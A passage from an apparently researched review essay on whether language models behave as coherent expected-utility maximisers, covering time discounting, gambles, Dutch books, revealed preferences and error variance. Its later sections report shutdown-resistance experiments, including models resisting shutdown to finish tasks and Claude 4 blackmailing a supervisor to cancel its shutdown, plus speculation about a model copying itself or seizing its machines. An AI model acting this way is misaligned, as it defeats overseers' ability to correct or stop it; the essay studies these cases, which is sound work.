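Exponential discounting, a common assumption that multiplies value by the same factor for each month of delay, also fitted larger models less well. Offered $1,000 now or another sum later, GPT-4o discounted hyperbolically, which means that value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose an agent values a sum t months away at 1/(1 + t) of its face value. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, which is worth only $750 to it. But it prefers $1,500 in thirteen months, worth $107, to $1,000 in twelve, worth $77,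 and it will reverse that choice when the year is up. An agent with a fixed discount factor, as in a standard Markov decision process, never reverses its choice in this way.

### Choices between gambles

Tak and colleagues measured the share of a model's decisions that complied with all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Violations were widespread, but models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied more often than models that answered at once. This held across model families and sizes.

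Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, came close to maximising its average winnings, switching from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout became larger. But it also strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to an unknown chance. One such choice might reflect a pessimistic guess about the unknown chance, but an agent that avoids the unknown bet whichever outcome it pays on cannot be assigning probabilities that add up to 1.

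Prompts also easily changed the model's attitude to risk. When told to feel fear, it refused almost every gamble, however good the average payout. Its axiom scores fell only modestly under such prompts. A model can therefore be fairly coherent within each prompt and still have no single utility function that covers all of them.

Such tests cannot detect some violations. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions rule nothing out when the collection of options is finite. An agent that puts safety before everything else violates continuity, but it may look like an expected-utility maximiser unless someone offers it a small enough risk in exchange for a large enough benefit.

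In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose, without writing out any reasoning, between investments described by their average return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models rejected investments that were clearly worse than another on offer. However, reordering the options or adding a third investment that nobody should want could change how strongly a model favoured an option.

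The second effect matters for Thornley's three shutdown theorems, which all assume that a preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other options are available. Buchanan and Foster found that the effect usually changed the strength of a preference but not the ranking, so the assumption is most likely to fail when two options are nearly equal in value. They also trained an open-weight model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. Developers may therefore be able to set some features of a model's preferences that the axioms leave open.

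### Dutch books and money pumps

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for Dutch books, or sets of bets that guarantee a loss, against 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They asked for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate conversation. They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee for each unit staked:

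max over b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], with Σ |b_i| ≤ 1.

Here p_i is the probability the model gave for event i, b_i is the trader's stake on it, and M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A trader who bets a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third against the wide one gains 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

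The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately. But coherence on this test does not simply rise with each generation, since GPT-OSS-120B was released in August 2025 and is older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

Ninety-five per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so its contradictions were not random noise. They increased when the user made an irrelevant remark, such as mentioning having had coffee that morning, and increased most when the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. The contradictions almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt.

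That last result makes it harder to say what counts as the agent. Separate conversations with a model share no memory, so the model can't detect in one conversation that its answer conflicts with an answer it gave in another. The pressure towards coherence that Omohundro and Grace describe works only if something detects the losses that incoherence causes. A single long run of an AI system may therefore fit the axioms much better than thousands of separate copies taken together, and a trader could exploit the copies by asking each one a different question.

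*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such conflicts. It proves that a model that perfectly predicts text, the standard training objective, will be incoherent across contexts. Suppose people assert a certain claim more often in one language than in another. A perfect predictor will give the claim a different probability in each language. But a questioner's choice of language is no evidence about whether the claim is true, so a coherent model would give it the same probability in both.

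Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed money pumps and Dutch books against language models. He also describes a test for choices from a budget, such as how a model would spend $10 on apples and bread.

| Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What the model buys | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

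In each row, the model could have bought the basket from the other row and kept $2. No utility function that always rises with the amount of food explains both choices. One measure of the inconsistency is the smallest share of the budget that would have bought the other basket. The model scores 0.8 here, and a consistent chooser scores 1. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in an early study, although the study used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

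Andrews proposes using such measures as training penalties. These would need no human labels, because the researcher knows in advance how the answers must fit together. He cites evidence that training can reduce these inconsistencies even when that isn't its purpose. In one study, rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made its forecasts harder to exploit. This supports the claim that optimisation tends to produce coherence, at least where incoherence lowers the reward. Andrews adds that a model could pass every test and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

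### Goals fitted to a model's decisions

A fitted utility function is more useful for safety if it predicts what a system will do in other situations. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this with medical decisions. A model stated the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, chose whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers then found the penalties for each kind of error that best explained its choices.

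For example, suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. If the chance of illness is 60 per cent, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.4, against 2.4 for ruling it out, so the model should diagnose it. At 20 per cent, either verdict has an expected loss of 0.8, so the model should defer.

The table shows how often the models' decisions matched those that minimise expected cost.

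| Model | Using the costs the model reported | Using costs fitted to its decisions | Using fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own goals poorly, so asking a system what it values is a bad substitute for watching it choose. In the last column, reminding a model of its own estimate made its decisions far more consistent, but it also changed the fitted costs and made the model less willing to defer. This is only partial support for expected utility theory, which separates beliefs from utilities, so that new information about probabilities should not change the costs. For these models, one cannot assume that changing the beliefs leaves the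 goals unchanged.

### Preferences that do not motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether a model will work harder for an outcome it says it prefers. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were saving people of various religions or nationalities, saving animals of various species, and adopting various political policies. The fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 0.944, and at least 0.889 for every combination of model and outcome type.

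Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the promises. Zhou and Ackerman also tested other changes to the prompt.

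| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks highly | Promises an outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Makes no such plea | 76.8% |
| Calls the model a "world-class" writer or translator | Calls it a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The result in the first row is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome, but 25 of them improved when the prompt urged the model to do its best. The models therefore had room to improve, and the judges could detect it.

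Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't help, and even promising to save 1,000 lives worked no better than promising nothing. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

Suppose a better essay would raise the chance of winning from 10 to 20 per cent, and the model has the promised outcome as a goal. The means–ends principle then requires it to write the better essay, unless the effort would set back something else it cares about. If the models understood and believed the promise, then either their rankings don't describe goals or they failed to take an obvious means to their goals. Zhou and Ackerman favour the first explanation, which seems more likely because the same models wrote better essays when someone asked them to.

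The models may not have believed the promise. The harmful outcomes did affect their work, which suggests they took the consequences seriously. But safety training may teach a model to do worse work whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, whether or not it believes the promise.

The fitted utilities are still a good summary of how these models answer when asked to compare two outcomes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't guarantee that they also govern the models' behavior in other situations, because it covers only preferences among the lotteries in the formal model.

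A model's measured utilities don't show how it would act, which weakens both alarming and reassuring findings. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but this doesn't show that it would act to bring about such a trade. They also found that larger models generally gave lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion, but these models might still use coercion if it helped them finish a task.

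Models' stated preferences do predict some of their behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Stated preferences may therefore best predict behaviour in situations where the model also has to judge between options.

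*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the final round of several games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would receive. An argument about selfish or power-seeking AI would rely on preferences about this kind of outcome.

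### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what models do when they fail. A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a muddled one should fail differently on each attempt. The researchers therefore ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

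Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For programming tasks, the researchers scored each unit test as 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. The table shows their formula applied to a single test.

| How often the code passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
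|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

This kind of coherence is different from satisfying the axioms. GPT-OSS-120B repeated nearly all its contradictory forecasts word for word, so its errors would have almost no variance. An agent trained to choose at random between run lengths, as Thornley proposes, has high variance by design.

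The clearest finding is that variance accounted for a larger share of the errors made by Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this. When Hägele and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were much less consistent than the shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

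Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that minimises a simple function. Increasing the models' size reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it consistently.

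Averaging several answers reduces the variance in proportion to their number, but an agent that acts in the world often can't undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The finding that longer attempts are less consistent counts against the view that current models are steady optimisers, but the broader conclusion is less secure. One problem, shown in the table, is that error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate, so a model that improves on that test automatically appears less coherent. This makes comparisons between models on programming tasks harder to interpret, though it can't explain why longer attempts with similar accuracy are less consistent.

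Another problem is that the measure compares results only with the goal the researchers set. A programming agent whose real goal is to finish as quickly as possible might skip different parts of the work on each attempt and so fail different tests. The measure would count much of this as variance even though the agent's goal never changed. Hägele and colleagues think their own tasks rewarded roughly the right thing, but they worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias will dominate as models improve.

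### Shutdown resistance without the axioms

In Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment, GPT-5 stopped resisting once the user told it to allow shutdown. This instruction is very unlikely to have changed how well GPT-5's preferences satisfy transitivity or independence, so the axioms do little to explain the change in its behavior.

The means–ends principle explains the models' resistance to shutdown better. The models were in the same position as the robot fetching coffee, because they couldn't finish their maths problems after shutting down. The instruction to allow shutdown gave them a second goal, and they had to decide which mattered more. Grok 4 continued to favour the maths. Thorstad reports that it still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to allow shutdown even if this left its task unfinished. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when they said that allowing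 shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad also describes a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, who suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro was warned to allow shutdown and complied immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its work. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, it complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini. All three still complied when the prompt said that a newer model would replace them, and also when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

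This is good evidence that a general desire to survive did not cause the resistance. Members of Schlatter's team agree that the models were mostly trying to complete their task. But Omohundro and Bostrom did not assume such a desire. They predicted that a system will resist shutdown when shutdown would interfere with its goal, and the models did resist until the researchers changed the goal.

The follow-up is therefore more reassuring if developers can give a system a plain-language rule that excludes many harmful means at once, and can trust the system to put that rule before its task. If they have to name each harmful means in advance, an instruction about shutdown won't stop the system from finding another one.

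The behavior in an experiment by Anthropic is harder to explain by an assigned task. Claude 4 was given access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In a variation, most of the models Anthropic tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would pursue the same aims. Anthropic's researchers could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning or suspicion of the setup.

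### Extending the results to more capable systems

The trends in these studies are mixed. Larger models have fewer circular preferences, but they discount the future in a way that makes their choices inconsistent over time, and their errors on hard questions may become less consistent. Anyone who extends one of these trends to a much more capable system has to explain why it matters more than the others. Many of the models tested are also old by now. The experiments on shutdown and on consistent errors used models from 2025, and developers have since released systems that can work on their own for much longer.

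Training could also change what the tests measure. If developers start to penalise Dutch books, a model may learn to answer consistently when questions resemble those in training. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* predicts that a model trained to avoid Dutch books based on one level of logical pattern will avoid new ones at that level but not at the next. A good score would then be weak evidence of how the model chooses in complicated situations, and no evidence that it has stable goals.

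Models sometimes express suspicion that they are being tested. In a third of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in the follow-up experiment, it expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. That share rose to 89 per cent when it had a prior warning. A more capable system should be better at telling tests from real situations, so its behaviour in the two may differ more.

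A system can also become more dangerous without becoming more rational. None of these shutdown experiments gave a model a realistic way to cause a catastrophe. A future model with the same goals and the same inconsistent preferences might be able to copy itself to another computer or take control of the machines it runs on. If it believed that this would help it finish its task, the means–ends principle would predict that it would try.
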